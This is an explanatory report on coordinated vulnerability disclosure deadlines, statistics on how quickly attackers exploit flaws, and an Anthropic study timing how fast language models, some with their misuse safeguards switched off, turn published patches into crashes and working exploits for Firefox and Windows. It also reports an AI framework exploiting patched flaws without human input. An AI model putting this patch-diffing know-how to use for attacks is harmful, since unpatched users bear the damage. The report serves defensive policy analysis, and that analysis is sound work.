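# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure when AI speeds up exploit development

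## How coordinated disclosure works and why it has deadlines

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means reporting a vulnerability privately to the people who can fix it and publishing it later, on agreed or announced terms. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software should forbid, such as reading other people's files or taking over the machine. Secrecy gives the developer time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Many organisations that find flaws limit how long they keep them secret, and since the mid-2010s the best-known limit has been 90 days.

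AI has called this custom into question. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, explains that language models have made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw and have sped up the work of turning a published fix into an attack. Project Zero announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, and so did the AI company Anthropic, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Whether 90 days is too long depends on what the wait is supposed to achieve, which is easiest to see by following a single flaw from discovery to repair.

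### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* distinguishes five main roles. A finder identifies the flaw, a reporter notifies the vendor, the vendor makes or maintains the product, a deployer installs the fix, and a coordinator helps the others work together. One person can hold several roles, and the finder is often also the reporter. In open-source software, the vendor is usually a maintainer, the person or group that runs the project.

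Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source library that decodes image files. A Linux distribution includes the library, and a hospital runs that distribution on its servers. The distribution and the hospital are both "downstream" of the library, meaning they depend on its code and must adopt its fixes.

| Date | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | −2 | The researcher discovers the flaw |
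| 5 March | 0 | The researcher reports it privately to the maintainer |
| 10 April | 36 | The maintainer finishes writing a fix, but holds it back for testing |
| 24 April | 50 | The maintainer releases the fixed version |
| 28 April | 54 | The flaw gets its entry in the public CVE catalogue, which gives each disclosed flaw an identifier |
| 8 May | 64 | The distribution ships the fixed package |
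| 24 May | 80 | The researcher publishes the technical details |
| 29 May | 85 | An attacker uses the flaw for the first time |
| 18 June | 105 | The hospital installs the fix |

The researcher includes with the report a small image file that makes the library crash. This file is a proof of concept (PoC), which shows that someone can trigger the flaw. An attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the hospital's server. Turning a crash into an exploit can take a lot of extra work.

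The embargo, the period in which the parties keep the reported flaw secret, runs from 5 March to 24 April. The fix time, from private report to released fix, covers the same 50 days only because the maintainer finished before the disclosure deadline, which falls on 3 June under a 90-day policy. If the maintainer had still been working then, the researcher would have published anyway, ending the embargo before the fix was released.

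The patch gap starts when the fix becomes public and ends when users have installed it. It lasts 55 days for the hospital, which cannot install the fix for the first 14 because the distribution has not yet shipped the package. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". The patch gap can start earlier than a maintainer intends. If the maintainer had put the fix into a public code repository on 10 April, attackers could have studied it for two weeks before a release was available. Project Zero (2019) considers a public source-code fix usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it is not labelled as a security change.

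Time to exploit runs from a public event to the first known attack, and a figure means little unless that starting event is given. In the example, it is 35 days from the release of the fix, 31 from the CVE entry and 5 from the publication of the details. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) uses the same term for an interval that starts at the earliest recorded discovery, report or disclosure, which would give 87 days here.

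Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also show that outsiders can see little of the early timeline. They gathered open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks, and none of the records included the date when someone told the vendor. Data on fix times therefore has to come from finders or vendors who publish their own logs.

### Two different windows

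The example has two exploitation windows, though people often speak of "the exploitation window" as if there were only one. Up to 24 April the flaw is a zero-day, one with no public fix. The hospital cannot patch it and does not know it exists, and the danger depends on whether a second party finds the flaw independently (rediscovery) or hears of it through a leak. From 24 April to 18 June the flaw is an n-day, one with a public fix, but the hospital's machines are still unpatched. The danger then depends on how quickly attackers can build an exploit and how quickly the hospital installs the update.

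In *Full Disclosure and the Window of Exposure* (2000), the security writer Bruce Schneier divided the life of a flaw into five phases: nobody knows of it, a few people know, someone announces it, someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and the vendor issues a patch. The "window of exposure" is the area under a curve of danger against time, and it closes only as people install the patch. Schneier wrote that the phase in which a few people know could be an enormous risk or none at all, depending on who they are.

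Although the single curve represents total harm well, it doesn't show which part of that harm a disclosure deadline can reduce. A shorter deadline can shrink the zero-day period by hurrying the vendor, but it doesn't directly help a hospital that takes eight weeks to install an update.

### Full publication against open-ended secrecy

Deadlines grew out of a dispute over how to make vendors act. In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws told the vendor quietly, and after 1988 many told CERT/CC, which published nothing until a fix was available. *Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) reports that this secrecy gave vendors no reason to hurry, that many flaws went unfixed for years, and that some vendors threatened researchers who talked of publishing.

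Frustrated researchers turned to "full disclosure", posting complete details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with demonstration code. Working code is harder for a vendor to dismiss as theoretical than a vague warning. Schneier credited the movement with getting the industry to stop belittling vulnerabilities and fix them as fast as it could.

Attackers read the same lists, and in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, criticized the publication of exploit details. He pointed to five worms, or self-spreading programs, from the preceding year, including Code Red and Nimda. All of them used flaws for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and in some cases the worm writers had copied the published exploit code and even its file names. Culp argued that administrators need a fix or a workaround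 and can apply either without knowing how the attack works.

Culp's evidence is strong, but it concerns the patch gap. By Culp's account, vendors had released fixes well before the worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year earlier. The worms show what happens when exploit code circulates and users have not updated. They do not show that vendors would have written those fixes without the threat of publication, which Schneier argued was necessary. Both men could therefore be right, Culp about the period after a fix is released and Schneier about the period before.

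Schneier's own proposal already looked like a compromise. He argued that researchers should tell the vendor they would publish in a few weeks, and then do so. He also agreed with Culp that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible.

### From 45 days to "90 + 30"

By then, CERT/CC had given up waiting for vendors. From 9 October 2000, it would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, even if no fix existed. One motive was its reputation. Russ Cooper, who ran the NTBugtraq site, told Government Technology there was a constant belief that CERT knew about flaws and told only the vendor.

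CERT/CC (2000) explained its 45-day limit in the questions and answers that accompanied the policy. It argued against a shorter limit because 45 days was already "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet", and because a hasty announcement might not serve the public if there was no evidence of attacks. But if CERT/CC kept quiet until a fix arrived, finders who saw no prospect of orderly publication would go public themselves to pressure the vendor. CERT/CC would not distribute exploits. It could publish earlier if attacks were under way, and later if the repair meant changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days.

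Elsewhere, vendors still chose their own dates. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), Google complained that vendors invoked "responsible" disclosure to put off fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. Google suggested a maximum of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. Two weeks later the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, set its first deadline, at six months. According to iTnews' *ZDI bug bounty program imposes fix deadline for vendors*, it did so because 31 high-risk flaws had been waiting for more than a year, and a flaw reported to IBM was still open after 1,156 days. In the following six months ZDI reported 186 flaws and vendors patched nearly 90 percent of them, eWeek reported.

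By January 2015 ZDI had cut its limit to 120 days. Its manager, Brian Gorenc, told Lemos (2015), in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*, that nine years of data showed vendors patching faster under deadlines. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, credited the cut with reducing fix times further, but published no comparison to separate its effect from that of other changes. Under Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy*, ZDI publishes a limited advisory with mitigation advice if a vendor misses the 120-day deadline without a reasonable explanation. The company behind ZDI may also give its own customers protective filters on the day the vendor hears of the flaw, which leaves them less exposed than everyone else during the four-month wait.

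Project Zero started in mid-2014 with a 90-day deadline, as 9to5Google's *Google adds two-week grace period to Project Zero bug squashing initiative* confirms. Google's researchers had let vendors set the timing for more than a decade before that. Many fixes took over six months, according to Project Zero, and some never came. (Project Zero reserves the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for that older, vendor-timed arrangement. CERT/CC and Anthropic also apply it to policies with deadlines, and that is the usage here.)

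Google (2015) called its 90-day deadline a "middle-of-the-road" choice, compared with CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and ZDI's 120. Project Zero has since described it as ambitious but achievable. The number was a judgement about what vendors could manage, and neither explanation is based on a measured rate of rediscovery or speed of attack.

Vendors mostly met the 90-day deadline. Google counted 154 Project Zero flaws fixed by February 2015, 85% of them within 90 days. For the 73 reported and fixed since October 2014, the share was 95%, but that figure overstates vendors' speed. It excludes flaws that were still unfixed, so none of those counted could have taken more than about four and a half months.

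Missed deadlines led to disputes. On 11 January 2015 Project Zero published flaws in Microsoft software two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. Chris Betz of Microsoft wrote on the company's blog that this felt less like principle than like a "gotcha" that harmed customers. A month later Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix already scheduled. Of the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted from then until July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238, about one in eight, during the grace period. The other 60 became public with no fix available. The number fixed during the grace period suggests that some vendors work to the deadline, although flaws that are hard to fix would produce the same pattern.

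When its standard disclosure period was still 60 days, Google announced that it would publish flaws already under attack after seven days. According to Silicon UK's *Google Cuts Down Zero-Day Disclosure Period To 7 Days*, Google's engineers conceded that a week might be too short for an update but thought it was long enough for a warning and a workaround.

Willis (2020) reported that by January 2020 vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws Project Zero reported within the deadline. The team then turned to the patch gap, the delay between a fix's release and users installing it. In a one-year trial, it published the details of every flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, even if the fix came earlier. Vendors could therefore give users more time to update by releasing fixes sooner. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in vendors' behaviour, and vendors still objected that details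 came out before most users had updated.

The "90 + 30" policy of April 2021 therefore gave users separate time to install fixes. If the vendor released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero held back the technical details for 30 days after the release, as the researcher in the example does. If the vendor missed the deadline and had no grace period, Project Zero published the details at once. Willis admitted that the 30-day delay was a small step backwards for defenders, who use the details to test fixes and write detection rules. He expected to cut both periods soon, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but this didn't happen, and "90 + 30" stayed in force until November 2026.

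### What a 90-day embargo takes for granted

Ninety days of secrecy protects users only if four assumptions hold, at least roughly. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises a similar list by the security analyst Himanshu Anand, which splits rediscovery into two points and leaves out the vendor's workload.

The first assumption is that rediscovery is rare, though Project Zero never assumed that it doesn't happen. The team reasons that if only the vendor and the reporter knew of a flaw, nobody would need to hurry and a deadline would have little purpose. Google wrote in 2015 that skilled attackers often already know the flaws it finds in prominent targets. A 90-day embargo therefore depends on rediscovery being common enough to justify a deadline but rare enough to make three months of silence tolerable.

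Building an exploit also takes experts weeks, and Project Zero relies on this when it defends publishing flaws that have no fix. Its reports typically describe one link in a chain of flaws, and an attacker needs to do substantial further work to turn that into a reliable attack. Project Zero argues that anyone with the skill to do this could have found another flaw instead. This argument depends on that skill being scarce.

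Vendors must also be able to handle the number of reports. Each flaw has its own deadline, regardless of how many others the vendor has to fix. This was harmless when Project Zero found a few flaws a year in a given product, but Silvanovich writes that the team now finds several a week in some of the same targets.

Last, users have to install fixes before attackers are ready to exploit the flaws, which was doubtful from the start. Culp's worms spread through machines whose owners had ignored available patches, and Schneier described credit card thefts in early 2000 that relied on a flaw patched a year and a half earlier. The 30 days added in 2021 gave a head start only to people who install updates, and only if attackers could not work out the flaw from the fix.

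## How soon attacks follow disclosure, and what the statistics measure

Published estimates of how long attackers take to use a flaw range from minus seven days to 242 days. The lower figure is the mean for 2025 reported by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The higher figure is a median that the consultancy Steelwise calculated from the US government's list of exploited flaws. Both can be correct because they use different start and end points and cover different sets of flaws. Only some of the published estimates are relevant to whether the hospital can install a fix before attackers are ready.

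### What starts the clock and what stops it

Mandiant measures the time from a vendor's release of a patch to the first known attack, so the figure is negative when the attack comes first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean for 2025 was −7 days. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant works on these figures with Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was public.

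VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, measures the delay from the publication of a flaw's CVE entry, which it treats as the moment when defenders usually learn of the flaw, to the earliest evidence of an attack. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 flaws of any age for which such evidence first appeared in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts another 495 for the first half of 2026. The median delay was 120 days for the first group and 80 days for the second.

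Measuring from CVE publication instead of patch release can turn a positive delay into a negative one. In the image-library example, the maintainer released the fix on 24 April and the CVE entry followed on 28 April. Mandiant would record an attack on 26 April as two days after the patch, while VulnCheck would record it as two days before publication. This is why Garrity warns that an attack on the day the CVE entry is published does not always involve a zero-day.

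Other analysts measure the time until the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, measured this from CVE publication for 1,732 flaws and obtained Steelwise's median of 242 days. CISA listed 13.3% of them on or before the day of publication and 45% over a year later. The security company Rapid7 considered only newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity. Its median fell from 8.5 days to five during 2025, according to the security vendor Penligent. Rapid7's exclusion of old flaws probably explains most of the gap between 242 days and five.

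Listing dates also lag behind the attacks. Garrity found that in most cases in 2025, VulnCheck had evidence of exploitation before CISA listed the flaw, sometimes years before.

CrowdStrike, another security company, measures from the publication of a proof of concept (PoC). Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that attackers exploited 91% of the flaws in the company's sample within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes. But the sample contains only flaws that CrowdStrike had seen attackers exploit. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, omits that restriction and writes that attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public PoC code. CrowdStrike's sample cannot support this claim about all such flaws.

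| Data | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant for 2025, from Kutscher | Patch release | First known attack | Flaws tracked as exploited | Mean −7 days |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of attack | 495 flaws of any age | Median 80 days |
| Heaton | CVE publication | CISA listing | 1,732 flaws in CISA's catalogue | Median 242 days |
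| Rapid7 for 2025, from Penligent | Disclosure | CISA listing | New flaws of high or critical severity | Median 5 days |
| CrowdStrike for 2026, from Cerrudo | PoC publication | First observed attack | Exploited flaws with a public PoC | 91% within 48 hours |

### Why Mandiant's mean is negative

One very early attack can make the mean negative, so the mean of −7 days isn't enough to establish, as Kutscher takes it to, that "exploitation is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". Suppose attackers first use five flaws at −60, −10, 0, 5 and 30 days from the patch. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 0, and as many attacks come after the patch as before it. Without the flaw at −60, the mean would be +6.25 days.

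Rapid7's figures provide a real example of the same effect in the opposite direction. The median time to CISA listing was five days, but a few slow cases raised the mean, which *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) cites, to 28.5 days.

Kutscher is probably still right about the flaws that Mandiant tracks, because simple counts support the claim. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 analysis, or 70%, before a patch was available. The mean time to exploitation that year was still plus five days, which is possible even when most of the flaws are zero-days, if some of the other attacks come late enough.

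The mean also depends on how fast vendors release patches. If attackers strike on 1 March and the vendor releases a patch on 11 March, the delay is −10 days. If the vendor takes until 10 April, the delay is −40 days, though the attackers did nothing differently. The mean therefore combines the proportion of zero-days, how long attackers exploited them before a patch, and the speed of attacks after a patch. Help Net Security said the mean fell from 32 days to five in 2023 because the proportion of zero-days grew and attacks on patched flaws came sooner.

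The underlying dates are also rough. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, a news report on the 2023 analysis, the date of a first attack often stays private or is available only as a month or quarter. Mandiant assumed the latest plausible date in such cases, so the true delays were probably shorter than recorded.

The useful figure for the hospital in the example is the delay for n-days alone, which are flaws that attackers first use after disclosure. The security vendor StackHawk cites an earlier Google analysis in which attackers had used 12% of these flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The hospital installed its fix after 55 days, by which time attackers would already have been using more than half of such flaws. These percentages exclude the far larger number of flaws that nobody attacks.

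### The Zero Day Clock and unfinished cohorts

The Zero Day Clock, a website that appeared in early 2026 with the support of well-known security experts, including Schneier, gives much more dramatic figures. Tom's Hardware reported its central claim that time to exploit had fallen from nearly a year in 2021 to about a day in 2026. According to StackHawk, by August the site's trimmed mean, which excludes the most extreme values at both ends, was 2.3 years for flaws from 2018 and −23 hours for flaws from 2026. The site also extrapolated the trend to predict an average of one minute in 2028.

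StackHawk correctly argues that trimming makes the result harder to dismiss, since a few zero-days can't drag the mean down, but trimming doesn't account for attacks that haven't happened yet. Suppose ten flaws published in one year eventually come under attack after 1, 3, 7, 20, 60, 120, 200, 400, 700 and 1,000 days, a median of 90 days. Ten flaws published in a later year will come under attack after the same delays, but an analyst looks only 45 days after their publication. The analyst sees the attacks at 1, 3, 7 and 20 days and calculates a median of five days, even though attackers have not sped up.

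This explains why, in Tom's Hardware's report, no flaw from 2026 in the Clock's data stayed unused for more than six weeks, whereas about 24% of the previous year's did. The data include only flaws that attackers have already used, and in the first weeks of a year none of that year's flaws can show a long delay. StackHawk acknowledges that 2026 is a partial year. Following every group of flaws for the same length of time corrects the problem. In the invented example, a 45-day limit gives four attacks in each year.

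In the Clock's data, the delays for older years look too long because CISA's catalogue dates only from 2021. A flaw from 2018 that attackers had used at once could receive a catalogue date three years later. Since the recent delays look too short, the data would show a downward trend even if attackers had always worked at the same speed.

The Clock's definitions also changed. In February 2026, Zero Day Clock measured the time from a flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database to the earliest date in any of its exploit sources. Those sources included GitHub repositories that held only a proof of concept. *Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter* (2026), a critique by someone who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, found that by March the site excluded proofs of concept. The site still gave two definitions on different pages, one ending at confirmed exploitation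 and the other at the availability of an exploit.

The critic also argues that CVE dates are a poor starting point, because CVE entries do not record when a flaw became public. One entry with a 1999 number describes a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983. If a flaw is public for months before it gets a CVE entry, attacks in those months look like zero-day attacks. This may be one reason the Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89. The critic concedes that, without the Clock's raw data, it is nearly impossible to prove that the trend comes from skewed data, and also expects that AI could significantly cut the time needed to develop complex exploits.

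A redesigned version of the site addresses some of these objections. As of September 2026, Zero Day Clock's annual counts start in 2021 because earlier catalogues were not comparable, and the site carries a warning that the date a flaw was listed is not the date its exploitation began. Its comparison of how often attackers use flaws of different severity tracks every year's flaws for the same length of time, 90 days. These changes are sensible, and they undercut the comparison with 2018 that made the site famous.

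The same caution applies to the security company Cogent's claim that time to exploit has fallen from 125 days to half a day. The drop could reflect faster attackers, a change in how the start and end of the interval are defined, or the inclusion of recent flaws whose slower attacks haven't happened yet, so the figure alone is not evidence of how quickly a hospital must patch.

### VulnCheck's shorter median

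VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of the first evidence of attack, so its data include old flaws that attackers were slow to use. Its two main results for the first half of 2026 suggest opposite trends. The median delay fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests faster attacks. But the share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of CVE publication also fell, from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43%.

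The fall in that share may mean little, because 2025 looks like the exception. Garrity gives 23.6% for 2024. VulnCheck's table of delays shows where the shorter median comes from.

| Delay from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29.0%) | 116 (23.4%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9.0%) | 75 (15.2%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (25.8%) | 156 (31.5%) |
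| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10.4%) | 56 (11.3%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13.2%) | 37 (7.5%) |
| More than 4 years | 111 (12.6%) | 55 (11.1%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Attackers had used 38.0% of the flaws by day 31 in 2025 and almost the same share, 38.6%, in the first half of 2026. But flaws more than a year old fell from 36.2% of the total to 29.9%, and the share between 32 and 365 days grew. Both medians are in that middle range. When fewer very old flaws enter the data, the median delay gets shorter, even if attackers take just as long with new flaws as before.

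A surge in new CVEs can have this effect by itself. VulnCheck reports 45% more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. With many more new flaws to exploit, the typical exploited flaw will be younger.

The best sign of a real acceleration is the increase in flaws exploited 1 to 31 days after publication. Their share rose from 9.0% to 15.2%. Their number per half-year rose from about 40 to 75, while the number exploited on or before publication fell from about 128 to 116. This would fit a shift from zero-days towards quick attacks on flaws that vendors have just disclosed.

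It would also fit a change in who records flaws and attacks. VulnCheck can issue CVE entries itself, and it issued them for 81 of the 884 flaws in 2025 and 34 of the 495 in 2026. If it issues an entry because someone has already seen an attack, the flaw is automatically counted in the first row of the table. Content management systems, the programs behind many websites, also made up a larger share than in earlier years, at a third of the 2026 total. Patchstack, a company that tracks flaws in WordPress plugins, was the first to report attacks on 70 of the flaws.

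VulnCheck also made a fairer comparison by grouping flaws by publication date and counting only those attacked within 31 days of publication. It found about 200 such flaws from the first half of 2026, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The earlier figures must also cover half-years, because the table contains 336 such flaws for all of 2025. The count stayed flat although the number of CVEs grew sharply. VulnCheck warns that the 2026 count may still rise, because evidence of an attack often emerges long afterwards.

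The field data show that attackers exploit some flaws within days or hours of disclosure, and before a patch is available in many of the most serious cases. Patching those flaws slowly is dangerous, and VulnCheck cites the early attacks to support CISA's advice to patch some flaws within three days. It is much less certain that attacks on new flaws became faster between 2025 and mid-2026. The rise in the 1-to-31-day band suggests that they did, but the comparison over equal periods shows no clear change.

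Later reports do not settle the question. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, gives Rapid7's result for the third quarter of 2026. The figure measures only how quickly exploitation starts for vulnerabilities that are exploited, and one quarter's result does not establish a trend.

### How many flaws attackers use

The evidence that more flaws are being exploited is stronger. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), compares 2025 with the first eight months of 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that GTIG counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, against 127 in all of 2025. That is about 18 a month, up from 11. The number of flaws that GTIG rates as high risk rose from 28 to 75.

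Zero-days increased from an average of eight a month to 11, but GTIG attributes most of the growth to n-days. If the published averages cover the same flaws as the totals, they can be used for a rough check. Eight months at 11 zero-days a month makes 88, which leaves 53 n-days. The same calculation for 2025 gives 96 zero-days and 31 n-days. The number of newly exploited n-days would then have risen from between two and three a month to between six and seven, a much steeper increase than for zero-days.

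Disclosures grew even faster, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. GTIG saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The Zero Day Clock's charts show about 49,000 CVEs for 2025, so that year's 127 exploited flaws would be roughly 0.26%. The number of exploited flaws therefore rose, while the proportion barely changed. The figure for 2026 will increase as attackers exploit some of the flaws long after disclosure.

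VulnCheck's figures also show disclosures growing faster than attacks. Its count of KEVs rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the ratio of new KEVs to new CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. This ratio is several times GTIG's 0.23%, partly because VulnCheck counts old flaws among its new KEVs but divides only by new CVEs. VulnCheck also draws on far more sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were each the first to report at least one attack.

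The ratio can fall even if software has not become safer. According to the Zero Day Clock, part of the growth in CVEs comes from better record-keeping, because more organisations may now issue CVE entries. The site therefore does not divide one count by the other. Attacks can also go unrecorded. The Clock's decoy machines have recorded attempts on only a quarter of the KEVs, including 45% of those in network devices but 2% of those in operating systems.

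Defenders can narrow the list somewhat by severity. By the Clock's figures, attackers used 2.7% of critical flaws within 90 days of publication, compared with 0.92% of flaws in the next category down. But that next category contains so many more flaws that a defender who patched only critical ones would miss 61% of those under attack.

The low overall rate of exploitation matters as much to disclosure policy as the fast cases do. If ten thousand new CVEs appear in a month, attackers will exploit only a small share of them, but the full ten thousand add work for the people who must decide which flaws are urgent. Those people may have only days to decide about the flaws that attackers choose.

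### Flaws that AI found

A separate question is whether attackers prefer the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck combined the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of such flaws with Garrity's list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%. One of the 14 was among the 126 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws with AI.

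VulnCheck considers the 1.3% close to the overall rate of 1.4% and sees no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be attacked. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1.3% is the share of a fixed list of flaws that were attacked, while the 1.4% divides the number of attacked flaws of any age by the number of new CVEs. A fairer overall rate would be lower. The Clock shows about 36,000 CVEs for the first half of 2026. Even if those CVEs included all 347 KEVs in VulnCheck's table that were at most a year old, the rate would be just under 1%.

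AI-found flaws may therefore be attacked somewhat more often than average, but 14 cases are too few to be sure. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The lists may also include older flaws, which have had more time to be attacked.

A higher rate would not be surprising. Half of the flaws that GTIG identified as probably AI-found let an attacker remotely run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI systems at infrastructure and at the boundaries that protect privileged access. Flaws there would interest attackers regardless of who found them. GTIG adds that public data undercount AI-found flaws, because CVE entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting an entry.

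The patch gap can be very short for a flaw of this kind. For example, an AI research agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report for The Record, quotes GTIG's account of the attacks. One group was exploiting the flaw within four days of public disclosure, and five more were doing so within seven days. The attackers stole data, and some installed cryptocurrency miners.

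### Why the field data cannot isolate AI

AI found the BeyondTrust flaw, but GTIG's account does not establish that the attackers used AI to exploit it. Records of exploitation typically list the flaw, the date of the first evidence and the organisation that reported it, but they rarely show how the attacker wrote the code.

GTIG says AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. For discovery, it can cite flaws known to have been found by AI. For exploitation, it says only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI efficient for studying patches and published code and turning n-days into weapons. The growth in n-day attacks fits this explanation, but it would also fit an increase in serious flaws or in the number of public exploits that attackers can copy.

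Timing is another reason for doubt, because most of the fall in Mandiant's mean, from 63 days to five, took place between 2018 and 2023, before AI models could do much of this work. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations in 2025, does not consider 2025 a year when breaches were the direct result of AI. It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. The median time for one criminal group to hand its access to a victim's network to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which the report puts down to closer cooperation between criminals.

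By November 2026 there was direct evidence of AI in such attacks. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that GTIG and Mandiant had found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. This shows that at least one attacker has automated the work. To estimate AI's effect on the averages, analysts would also need to know how many attacks used such tools and how long the same attackers would have taken without them. Field records contain neither, but laboratory tests can compare how quickly different tools turn the same patch into an exploit.

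## How AI turns a published fix into an attack

A fix reveals a flaw because it changes the flawed code. Suppose the new version of the image library from the earlier example rejects files that declare an impossible width. Anyone who compares it with the old version can see that the old one accepted such files, and can guess that accepting them was dangerous. This comparison, called "patch diffing", narrows the search from a whole program to the few places that changed. The attacker still has to understand the mistake, find a way to trigger it (which gives a PoC) and turn that into an exploit.

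Attackers can make the comparison earlier and more easily when the source code is public. In an open-source project, they can read the change as soon as it enters the public repository, which may be weeks before users can install it. Companies such as Microsoft release only compiled programs, which lack the variable names and structure that make source code readable. Comparing two compiled versions takes much more work, and attackers can't start until the company ships the fix, which Microsoft normally does on the second Tuesday of the month.

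This work used to be slow. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. It also cites the WannaCry ransomware, which struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, and the "Citrix Bleed" flaw, for which a public exploit took about two weeks in 2023. WannaCry is a weak example because its makers reused a leaked exploit that was older than the patch. Such delays also include any time in which attackers had no particular reason to hurry, so finding out how long the work itself takes requires timing it directly.

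### Anthropic's test on Firefox

Xiao and colleagues did this in June 2026 using language models instead of human experts. The strongest model they tested was Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model and available only to selected organisations. They compared it with Anthropic's public Opus and Sonnet models, after switching off those models' safeguards against misuse.

The first half of the study used 18 fixes to SpiderMonkey, the engine that runs JavaScript in Firefox. For each fix, the model received the public source code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and runnable copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainer's own test from the change because it could have shown how to trigger the flaw. They also withheld Mozilla's advisory, the original finder's PoC, and the restricted bug report. The model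 worked on an isolated Linux machine with a command line and a text editor, but no internet access.

A PoC counted only if it crashed the old engine and not the fixed one, which ruled out crashes caused by other flaws. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should never be able to reach, and it too had to work only on the old engine. Each of six models got three attempts at a PoC for every flaw, with a limit of three million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. A model that succeeded got three more attempts, with the same limit, to turn its fastest PoC into an exploit.

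Mythos Preview produced a PoC for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes, 13 were done within 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours. It built working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These figures come from the fastest successful attempt on each flaw, timed from when that attempt began. To match them, an attacker would have to work on all the flaws at once, which is easy with software but hard for a small team of experts.

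Mozilla made the fix for the first exploited flaw public 18 days before it released Firefox 148. An attacker with this model could therefore have had an exploit 18 days before ordinary users had a repaired browser. This scenario is hypothetical, because Xiao and colleagues used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. It also assumes that the attacker knew which change to study. The researchers gave the model known security fixes, but someone watching the repository in early February would have had to find those fixes among all the other changes.

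The median wait from public change to release was 19 days across the 18 fixes. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it updates itself and is close to the best case for defenders.

### The same test on Windows

The second half of the study used 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The tested models' training data ended before Microsoft disclosed any of these flaws, so it could not have included a published exploit for them. Each flaw would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of that machine.

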